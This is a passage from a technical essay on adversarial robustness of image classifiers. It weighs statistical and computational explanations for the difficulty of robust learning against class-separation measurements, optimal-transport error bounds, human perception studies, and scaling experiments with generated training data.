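This hardness assumption was much weaker than the usual ones in cryptography. Von Ahn and colleagues called a problem hard if no current program solved it and AI researchers agreed that it was hard. If 1,024-bit numbers become too easy to factor, a cryptographer can switch to 2,048 bits. A CAPTCHA has no equivalent of a longer key, so its designer can only set several puzzles in a row. A program that solves one puzzle 10% of the time would then pass two of them 1% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually.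 They too described a "win-win", in which either the test keeps working or someone solves a useful AI problem.

Programs have learned to solve CAPTCHAs. *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reports of programs breaking the distorted-text test on Microsoft's Hotmail up to 60% of the time. According to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), current models that process both text and images can solve text and image CAPTCHAs with little difficulty. The paper proposes replacing them with overlapping audio recordings and pictures made of typed characters.

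This history gives some support to the optimistic reading. A CAPTCHA's distortions are much like the fixed attacker in the converse theorem, since they produce altered images that people could label and programs at first could not, though programs eventually learned to. But nobody had claimed that reading distorted words was hard for every efficient algorithm, and the models that now do it had vast amounts of training data. We therefore cannot infer from their success whether earlier programs lacked data or a good method. We can also infer little from it about attacks tailored to a particular network.

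### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

Ordinary learning, where there is no attacker, is a closer parallel. Kearns and Valiant used pseudorandom functions to construct classification tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn. The keyed-function task builds on this construction. Some small neural networks also have behaviour that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn from examples, so training one network to match another is intractable in the worst case.

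Engineers nevertheless train large networks successfully every day. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes that no single classical framework can fully explain this success. After a chapter on the cryptographic hardness of learning networks, the book discusses what becomes learnable under assumptions about the data distribution. Photographs evidently do not resemble the worst case for ordinary learning, so they are less likely to resemble it for robust learning.

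The parallel has a weakness, though. Networks succeed at ordinary image classification, which shows that the worst case does not matter there, but they do much worse under attack, so we lack the same evidence for that setting. An attacker also chooses inputs that a camera would rarely produce, so the favourable properties of natural photographs may not carry over to those inputs.

Hardness can also depend on which examples the learner receives. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that, if one-way functions exist, some tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples distributed like the test data become learnable with differently chosen training examples. So robust learning might be feasible with better-chosen training images even if it is intractable with ordinary photographs.

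### Easy to generate, hard to infer

A malicious trainer can use cryptography to hide a weakness in a network so that no one can find it by any efficient inspection. This is not evidence about ordinary training, because it relies on a secret that the trainer plants deliberately, which nobody does in an honestly trained network.

The best reply on behalf of the computational explanation is that a hard problem could arise without anyone designing it, because natural processes may produce data from hidden variables that are hard to infer, even when generating data from them is easy. Degwekar and colleagues built a task with this property from a one-way permutation. A program can produce the data quickly, but no efficient classifier can recover the hidden string behind an input. Similarly, computing a photograph from the positions of objects, their surfaces and the light is fairly straightforward,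 but recovering the scene from the photograph can be much harder. If the label depended on a variable that is hard to recover, and an attack removed the easier clues, robust classification could be intractable.

Human vision is the main evidence against this possibility for everyday photographs. People recognise cats quickly and fairly robustly, so the relevant variables cannot be too hard to infer for a system that already has a method for it. A defender of world 4 can answer that the brain has something like a trapdoor. But no designer gave the brain a key, as happens with the robust classifier in the keyed-function task. Evolution and experience had to find a robust classifier through a search with limited time, which suggests that finding one is feasible in some sense, although evolution may have used far more computation than any training run.

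This argument works only where people can read the label from the picture. It is weak for a medical scan labelled with the result of a later biopsy. The disease affects both the scan and the biopsy result, but the doctors who supplied the label did not have to infer it from the scan, so their ability to label it does not show that an efficient robust classifier exists.

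## What measurements of image datasets show

Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, but researchers can measure the photographs they have. Their measurements are strong evidence against world 1, in which no robust classifier exists. Other experiments show that images, like the artificial tasks, contain easy clues that a small change can reverse. It is much harder to tell from a dataset whether learners lack examples, computing power or a good method.

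### Distances between classes

An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation budget. If no two images from different classes are that close, some classifier gets all of them right under attack. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether four datasets meet this condition. For every training image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label in ℓ∞ distance, and they did the same for every test image against the training set.

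| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class's training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of 73,257 pictures, namely two copies of one image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar flaws. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair differs by about 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. An attacker would need a limit of 27 steps per image, more than three times the usual eight, to make those two images identical. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are typically well separated too.

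Yang and colleagues also proved that separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, it is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

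This classifier needs the distance to every possible cat picture, including those that nobody has taken. With only a training set, the obvious substitute is to copy the label of the nearest training image, which may be far away. Prach and Lampert measured how the distance to the nearest image shrinks as CIFAR-10 grows, and found that it shrinks as if the images had about 28 dimensions. At that rate, doubling the dataset brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.5% closer. They estimate that at least 10³¹ images would be needed to reduce the ℓ2 distance to about 1.

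### Why separation reveals little about learning

Wide gaps between classes are easy to find in high-dimensional data. The ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest difference across their 3,072 pixel values, so it is large for almost any two different photographs, whatever they show. If the images were labeled at random, the classes would still be far apart, except for near-duplicates. A classifier could be robust on the training set, but no rule would predict the label of a new image.

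The hard tasks also pass the separation test. In the keyed-function task, the error-correcting code makes the encodings of different messages differ in more than a quarter of their bits. A sample of any size would therefore show a wide gap between the classes, even though no efficient learner can become robust. The hypercube task, which needs exponentially many examples, also has well-separated classes if we ignore the small coordinate that reveals the label. Separation is therefore evidence against world 1, but we can't use it to distinguish between the other four worlds.

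A sample can also miss close pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some dogs may look like cats, but argue that such pictures must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. In CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images came closer than 0.220 to a training image from another class, so we can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 10,000 new images would come that close. This estimate covers only closeness to the 50,000 training images, not to every possible image.

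### The lowest possible error on a sample

When images from different classes do lie close together, researchers can calculate how many errors are unavoidable. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes at a time. They linked every pair of images from opposite classes that an attacker could make identical. Under attack, a classifier can be right about at most one image in each linked pair, because it must give identical images the same label.

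The next step is to find as many linked pairs as possible that have no image in common. Suppose each class has 2,000 images and the largest such set has 200 pairs. Every classifier must then fail on at least 200 of the 4,000 images, or 5%. By a classical theorem about matchings, some classifier fails on no more than 200. The calculation is a case of optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for moving one image onto another is 0 if the attacker can make the two identical, and 1 otherwise.

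Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error under the ℓ∞ norm, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual one. For MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, it was almost always zero below 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

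These bounds also describe a sample. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) notes that at large budgets, the lowest possible error may be above zero for the true distribution even where it is zero for the sample. The paper therefore also gives bounds for a smoothed version of the data, with Gaussian noise around each image.

With more than two classes, conflicts can involve several images at once. If an attacker can make any two of three equally common images (a plane, a bird and a ship) identical, but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two remaining candidates is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier has to guess among three and is right only a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, included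 such conflicts in bounds for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets.

They compared these bounds with the best certified models of the time. On CIFAR-10, the best model had an error of 60% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, and the best at 2.0 had an error of 80%. On MNIST, the errors were 27% at a budget of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. The lowest possible error was zero in all four cases. Conflicts among three or four images had little effect on the bounds. CIFAR-10 had millions of these conflicts at a budget of 3, but they did not change the bound.

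García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, also found that they could safely ignore the more complicated conflicts. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended the method from counting errors to cross-entropy, the error measure that most networks minimise in training.

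The theoretically optimal classifier may memorise a known set of images, but a useful model has to classify new ones. A large gap between trained models and this optimum therefore does not show that robust learning is computationally hard, or that a better method would close the gap.

In another comparison, more relevant to training methods, Dai and colleagues tested how well a network fits its own training images. They adversarially trained it on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a perturbation budget where the lowest possible error was near zero, the network's error was still about 60%, compared with 67% for guessing. Computational hardness cannot explain this failure, because a classifier that compared each input with the stored training images would be fast and almost perfectly robust on them. The fault must lie with the network or its training, as in world 5. But a method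 that fixed only this problem might still do badly on new images.

### Measuring concentration

One argument for world 1 relies on a property called concentration of measure. In some high-dimensional distributions, any region that contains even a small share of the inputs is close to almost all the others. For example, if a region contains 5% of a standard Gaussian distribution, at least 91% of the distribution lies in the region or within a distance of 3 from it, however many dimensions there are. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 55, so 3 is a small change. If photographs were distributed like this, a classifier that was wrong on 5% of them would have adversarial examples close to almost all the rest.

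In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether real images have this property. They searched for a region that contains at least 5% of CIFAR-10 but has as few other images as possible within the budget of it. Their method encloses dense clusters of images in boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the region where a classifier errs. The best region they found contained 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% were in it or within 8/255 of it.

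They repeated the search for a larger region, with its size chosen to match the ordinary error rate of a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018. That region grew from 14% of the images to 29%, whereas attacks made the network fail on 53%. So at least 24 percentage points of the network's errors under attack had some other cause.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary, and found regions that grow even less. Their best region for CIFAR-10 grew from 5.2% of the images to 6.3% at the same budget. Concentration therefore explains almost none of the vulnerability of real networks on this dataset.

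However, these figures describe a hypothetical classifier that gives the true label to every image outside the chosen region, and nobody knows how to compute those labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that learning such a classifier may be infeasible, and Prescott and colleagues leave the question open. The measurements refute one argument for world 1, but they do not show that a robust classifier can be learned or even run.

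The chosen regions may also be unlike the mistakes that real classifiers make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) requires the errors to fall on images whose labels are uncertain, as the errors of good networks tend to. For CIFAR-10, concentration alone gives an estimated limit on robust accuracy of up to 90%. The restriction lowers this estimate in the same setting, so concentration alone probably overstates the robust accuracy that classifiers can reach.

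### What human vision can and cannot show

Human vision provides evidence that none of these calculations can provide. People label new photographs within a fraction of a second, and the changes that defeat networks rarely affect people's answers. This counts against world 1 and against world 2, in which a robust classifier exists but nothing could compute it efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues used human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, though they noted that people make some errors.

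Small changes can mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that fooled several networks at once. People who saw the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second chose the wrong class more often. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of a picture and say, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two of the 255 brightness steps. But preferring one version in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a network mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

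Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a stronger effect in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (2023). Small changes designed to fool adversarially trained networks often affected people's answers, while changes of similar size designed to fool ordinary networks had hardly any effect.

This matters because robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the budget, and nobody can compute the worst change for a brain. Researchers instead design attacks on networks and hope the same attacks work on people, so they may be overestimating human robustness. Even so, people do far better than ordinary networks against all the attacks tried so far, which is enough to count as evidence against world 1.

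We can infer little from human vision about how much data and computation robust learning requires. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has seen the world for about 79 million seconds by the age of five. At three glances a second, that is more than 230 million views, nearly 5,000 times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The child also sees objects move and can pick them up, and evolution shaped the visual system long before the child was born. Human success is compatible with world 3, where the brain has had enough data, with world 4 with a trade-off, where all that data makes an otherwise intractable computation feasible, and with world 5, where the brain uses a better method than we do.

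### Clues that a small change can reverse

In the artificial tasks, networks learn something fragile because of the label-revealing coordinate, even when the classes are far apart and people can tell them apart robustly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for something similar in photographs. They defined a non-robust feature as a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

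Ilyas et al. (2019) altered each CIFAR-10 training image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 to make an ordinary network assign it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a network trained on the original data.

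A stricter version of the experiment gave every image the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from what people see in these images would label ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost nothing right. The network trained on them still classified about 44% of the ordinary test images correctly. It must have learned from the tiny changes made to the training images, so the patterns in those changes also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

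Not every adversarial example works this way. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed small changes that fool one network, but a new network trained on the changed images learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Adversarial examples can therefore come from quirks of individual networks as well as from fragile clues in the data.

Prach and Lampert looked for fragile clues without using an attack. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first few components capture broad patches of light and colour. The researchers kept only some of the components and trained two networks on what remained. One was an ordinary network, and the other had limited sensitivity, which allows its answers to be certified. The certified figures are for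 perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using components that hold only about 2% of the variance, while the certified network does no better than chance on them. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, were enough for 39% accuracy.

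Prach and Lampert compare the mixed dataset, made of components 1–16 and 513–3,072, to their hypercube task. The mixed dataset's large components are easy to fit but generalise poorly, while its small ones generalise well but are fragile. The comparison is fair for this dataset but less so for CIFAR-10 itself, because the mix leaves out components 17–512, which carry much of the robust signal. Adding these to the first 16 components raises certified accuracy from 31% to 61%, almost as high as with the whole image.

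An attacker also cannot erase the small components the way they could erase a label-revealing coordinate. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the part of a typical image in components 513–3,072 has an ℓ2 length of about 2, while the attacker's budget is only 0.14. The attacker can reverse the pattern that a network has learned in these components, but most of their content remains. The certified network's failure therefore does not rule out a robust classifier that uses them.

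### The signal that remains

Images therefore contain clues much like those in the artificial tasks. This does not favour the cryptographic explanation, because the hypercube task has the same kind of clue and is hard only for lack of data. The cryptographic task differs in that its examples contain enough information to find the rule that remains. So for photographs, we need to know how much of the robust signal a learner can find.

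Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a "robustified" training set. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original image. They then gave the new picture the original's label. The new picture should contain the patterns that the robust network uses and few of the fragile ones.

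They trained an ordinary network on these pictures, without any attacks during training, and it classified about 85% of normal test photographs correctly. Under attack, its accuracy was about 48% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and 22% at 0.5, compared with about 4% and 0% for a network trained in the same way on the original images. Ordinary training therefore finds a partly robust classifier once most of the fragile clues are gone. In the keyed-function task, by contrast, an efficient learner has nothing it can use once the label bit is removed.

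However, the experiment required an existing robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had trained that network on the same 50,000 images with feasible computing power, so an efficient learner could already find the patterns it passed on. The robust network scored about 71% at a budget of 0.5, compared with 22% for the network trained on the new pictures. So much of the robust signal in CIFAR-10 is learnable, which rules out a version of world 4 in which efficient learners can do no better than guess. The dispute is about the other 29% of images, and the robustified set cannot settle it because the network used to build that set also fails on them.

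## Experiments that add data or computing power

Researchers have tried to make image networks more robust by giving them more photographs, images from generative models, more weights and longer training. Nearly all of these changes have helped, usually by a few percentage points at a time. Most experiments change the data and the computing power together, so it is harder to tell whether the networks had lacked data, computing power or both.

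### More photographs, the same amount of training

Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. To keep the amount of computation fixed, they made k times as many passes through a subset k times smaller than the full dataset. Each doubling of the number of training images raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points, for image changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 36/255.

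Their results on other datasets suggest that this steady rise is the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on very little data performed close to chance, and the curve was almost flat. On MNIST, where accuracy was already high, the curve flattened near the top.

These curves count against the strict version of world 4, which predicts a plateau. They fit both world 3 and a trade-off between data and computation.

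The curve also has a different shape from the one for the hypercube task, where accuracy under attack first rises in proportion to the number of examples, so each doubling adds twice as much as the one before. On CIFAR-10, each doubling adds about the same amount. Prach and Lampert do not know why, but they suggest a possible reason. If the answer for a test image depends only on the few training images most similar to it, the n-th training image is among those few with a probability proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over any doubling of the dataset is about 0.69, so every doubling would improve about the same share of answers.

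With all 50,000 photographs, their network had a certified robust accuracy of 62%. If each doubling of the data kept adding five points, reaching 90% would require about 2.4 million photographs. The real number is probably higher, because gains shrink near the top of an S-shaped curve.

Prach and Lampert also kept the dataset fixed and trained for longer. Accuracy rose at first, but each doubling of the training time added less and the curves flattened, as expected in World 3. However, the experiment tested only one way of using extra computing power, which was to train the same network on the same pictures more times.

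### Networks that fit the training set and fail on new images

Rice, Wong and Kolter described a related problem, robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). As adversarial training continues, a network keeps getting more robust on its training images, but its robust accuracy on test images eventually starts to fall. Stopping training when robust test accuracy peaked gave about as much robustness as most of the more elaborate training methods of the time.

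Prach and Lampert deliberately produced an extreme case by turning off the random crops and flips that normally vary the training images, requiring a larger margin between the class scores, and training for 3,000 passes through the training set. One of their networks became almost perfectly robust on the training set, even to ℓ2 changes of length 1, about seven times the usual budget. It did much worse on test images at every budget.

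So the network was large enough to represent a function that is robust on all 50,000 images, and training found such a function. The poor test results at these budgets must have another cause.

But fitting a training set robustly is much easier than finding a rule that works on new images. In both the keyed-function and the hypercube task, a learner that only matched each input to the nearest stored example would be perfectly robust on the training set but no better than chance on new strings or corners. We therefore can't tell from robust overfitting whether a network lacks examples or computing power.

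Prach and Lampert also tested whether the special layers in certified networks prevent the networks from generalising. They trained the same architecture with different values of one setting in the loss function. With one value, the network classified 93.2% of unattacked test images correctly but had no certified robustness. With another, it classified 76.8% of unattacked images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 61.7%. The architecture can generalise well and can fit the training set robustly, but nobody has trained it to do both at once.

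The design of the network does matter, though. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a new kind of certified network that reached 73.2% at the same budget after training on the original photographs alone. The oldest designs in the paper's comparison, from 2021, reached between 61% and 63%. At Prach and Lampert's rate, it would take about two doublings of the dataset to match that improvement. This fits world 5, in which researchers have not yet found the best method.

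### Half a million unlabelled photographs

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and four co-authors tested whether robust learning needs more labels or only more images. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10, taken from the much larger web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used an ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, to guess labels for the new ones. Adversarial training on all the images then gave a robust accuracy of about 59.5% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, over five points more than earlier methods. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) lists two other vision papers from 2019 in which unlabelled data helped.

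Carmon and co-authors also proved that, in the model with two Gaussian clouds, guessed labels are enough for the extra inputs that robustness requires. In the earlier numerical example, a classifier built from one labelled input can label 24 more almost without error, and averaging all 25 gives a robust classifier.

Robust accuracy rose when researchers added real photographs to the training data, which seems to be good evidence for world 3. Gowal and colleagues found a larger effect in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020), where a large network's robust accuracy was about 57% without the extra photographs and about 66% with them.

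### Images from a generator

A year later, Gowal and different co-authors got the same improvement without new photographs. For *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), they trained a generative model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used it to produce many more similar images. An adversarially trained network of the same size then reached 66.1%.

In the earlier experiment, adding half a million photographs raised robust accuracy by about nine points, but adding pictures derived entirely from the original dataset raised it by about as much. The photographs may have contained new information, but the network could evidently reach 66% robust accuracy without it.

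*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, used a newer type of generator and raised the figure to 70.69%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71%. A network they trained on 300 million generated images and no real photographs scored 71.7%.

Generated images also reduce robust overfitting. Hu and colleagues found that when they trained their certified network on only the original photographs, making it four times larger helped at the smallest perturbation budget but hurt at larger ones. With generated images, the same network improved at every budget, and doubling its size improved it further.

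| Weights in the network | Training images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | Original | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | Original | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Original and generated | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Original and generated | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

### Why a generator can help without new information

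It seems odd that a dataset could improve a network by way of copies of itself. Whatever a generator adds has to come from its training images, its design or random numbers. If D is the unknown distribution of photographs, S the training set and G the generated images, then

I(D; S, G) = I(D; S)

where I measures how much the data reveal about D. The generated images reveal nothing about D that the training set does not already reveal.

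Training a generator on 50,000 photographs and then training a classifier on its samples is, taken as a whole, a way of learning from those 50,000 photographs. If this procedure reaches 66%, then 50,000 photographs are enough for 66%, and the older method's 57% was not a statistical limit.

In the Gaussian cloud example, a generator can help a learner that hasn't made full use of its data. Suppose a learner has 25 examples but uses only one, so an attacker can reverse nearly all its answers. A generator fitted to all 25 would use their average to place its two clouds. A classifier trained on a million generated examples would end up very close to that average and would be robust. A learner that had already averaged the 25 examples itself would gain nothing from the generator.

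Generated data would not help in the hypercube and keyed-function tasks, because no efficient generator could reliably produce correct new examples. The improvement on CIFAR-10 means that neither kind of barrier was limiting the older methods.

World 5 explains this most directly, because a better method got more from the same data. A mild trade-off is also possible, since training a generator and then a classifier on millions of its images takes a lot of extra computing. On that reading, researchers used the extra computing to get what more photographs would have given them with little computing.

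The generated images don't need to be realistic to help. Gowal and co-authors got some improvement from random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which look nothing like photographs. Part of the benefit may be that a network cannot memorise images that hardly ever repeat.

This affects how we should read some of the evidence for world 3. Prach and Lampert extended their curves with up to a million of the images generated by Wang and colleagues. Certified accuracy kept rising, although their own certified networks eventually gained little unless they were made larger. But generated images do not add information the way new photographs do. Each run also made 3,000 passes over its dataset, so more images meant more computing. This part of the curve therefore measures how much certified accuracy can be gained from 50,000 photographs with a generator and more computing.

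### Outside information in the extra images

The argument works only if the experiments use no outside data, and some studies do use it. The certified record that Prach and Lampert cite, 78.1%, comes from a 2024 study that used a model trained on 940 million other images to filter a million generated images. Hu and colleagues reused the generated images in 2026, so their improvement from 73.2% to 79.2% may be partly due to the 940 million images.

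| Work | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and co-authors (2019) | 500,000 web photographs | The photographs themselves |
| Gowal and co-authors (2021) | Generated images | No outside images; labels from a CIFAR-10 classifier |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | Up to 50 million generated images | Quality scores for generators |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | Up to 300 million different generated images | Quality scores for generators |
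| Hu and colleagues (2026) | Generated images from a 2024 paper | A filter trained on 940 million images |

The quality score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. It compares generated and real images by the responses of a network that was itself trained on ImageNet. Choosing the best of seven generators by such a score conveys fewer than three bits of information, far too little to teach a classifier to recognize cats. Researchers have also spent years designing generators that score well on FID, which may have added somewhat more information. But that information is about how to model images in general, and world 5 allows for better modeling methods.

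### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how performance changes with the size of the network and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to 238 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10-style images. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights, and they trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. One of their formulas is

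L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L combines the loss on attacked test images with the loss on ordinary ones, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. For images of perfect quality, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Accuracy under attack is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 · L.

For a network with 316 million weights trained on 100 million perfect images, the term for network size is about 0.06, the term for data is about 0.14, and the loss is about 0.68, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74.5%. Doubling the number of images would raise accuracy by about 1.6 points, and doubling the network size would raise it by about 0.7. Halving the data term would require 20 times as many images.

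Even with unlimited data and a network of unlimited size, the loss would not fall below E = 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. For images from the best generator in the study, the fitted floor is about 0.56, or about 84%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that networks could reach about 84% using current generators and the 50,000 original photographs, well above any network so far. Only the improvement from 84% to 90% would require better generators or more photographs.

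Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. By their formula, the most efficient use of that much computation is to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on more than 40 trillion images. Their record network used on the order of 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. Adversarial training itself accounts for part of the computation, because a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

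The formula also cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more computing power, because each network in the runs it is based on trained on nearly every image only once. A larger D therefore means both more distinct images and longer training, and any improvement could come from either.

The study did show that researchers had been using computing power inefficiently. With the same amount of computing as the previous record-holder, which reached 70.69%, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% because it trained on more generated images. This is a small but clear example of a better method improving the result without more photographs.

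### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the predicted 90% ceiling came from their networks or from the test. They collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and three members of the team labelled the attacked versions. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

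Some attacked images had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed the wrong animal. The team called an image invalid if at most one of four judges (the three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, unless that judge was a person with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

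These images are a small part of world 1, because no classifier should be expected to give the original label to a picture that now shows something else. Measuring the distances between photographs did not reveal them, because no dog photograph in CIFAR-10 is close enough to a horse photograph for an attacker to make the two identical. Yet an attacker can apparently turn a horse photograph into a picture that people call a dog.

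The attack did not cause all the human errors, though. On the unattacked versions of the same 2,629 images, people scored about 25 points higher but still got more than a tenth wrong. So around three of the 9.5 points that people lost come from photographs that are hard to recognise even without an attack. The estimate also depends on three judges who all worked on the project, and on attacks designed to fool a network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower the human score further.

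Invalid images make the benchmark look harder than it is, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people. Removing them raises the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the difference stays at about 17 points.

### Larger networks and datasets

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) used a different method and were similarly pessimistic about adding computing power. They trained networks of different sizes and found that extra computing power improved adversarial training less than ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published results exactly, which suggests that small differences in the training set-up can account for part of a record-setting result.

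Larger networks help more on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, than on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues trained certified networks on 400 of ImageNet's classes. Making the network four times wider raised certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 1. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a larger network lost accuracy at the higher budgets. Accuracy thus seems to be limited more by data on CIFAR-10 and more by network size on ImageNet.

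Better training recipes have also improved the ImageNet results. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a robust accuracy of 41.78% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 38.14% for the leading RobustBench entry at the time. Weaker random variation of the training images was one of its main changes. The highest ImageNet figure in the survey by Bunzel is 62.12%.

The largest test with real images is probably *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), by Wang, Li, Zhu and Xie. They adversarially trained a large network on about a billion images from the web and beat the previous record for ImageNet accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 11.4 points. The web images could have supplied new information, but the network and the computing power grew along with the dataset, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

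Studies that compare finished models have the same problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks succeeded about 3.2 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in training images. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59).

Researchers can also add computing power when a model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this mainly on models that process both images and text, and found large gains in robustness, provided that training had prepared the model to use the extra computing power. Those gains are hard to compare with the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, which usually answer in a single step.

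The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still the 75.28% in Bunzel's survey of July 2026, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two networks have the same architecture, but the record holder adds MeanSparse, a step after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. MeanSparse improved robust accuracy about as much as the scaling law predicts for doubling the data, with very little extra computation. Both networks date from 2024, so the top of the leaderboard has not changed for about two years.

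### Slow gains and milder kinds of hardness

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% in the first strong adversarial training experiments to about 75%. If it were computationally hard to learn a robust classifier that beats chance, accuracy would be near 10%. Classifying some images robustly could still require a rule that is hard to find.

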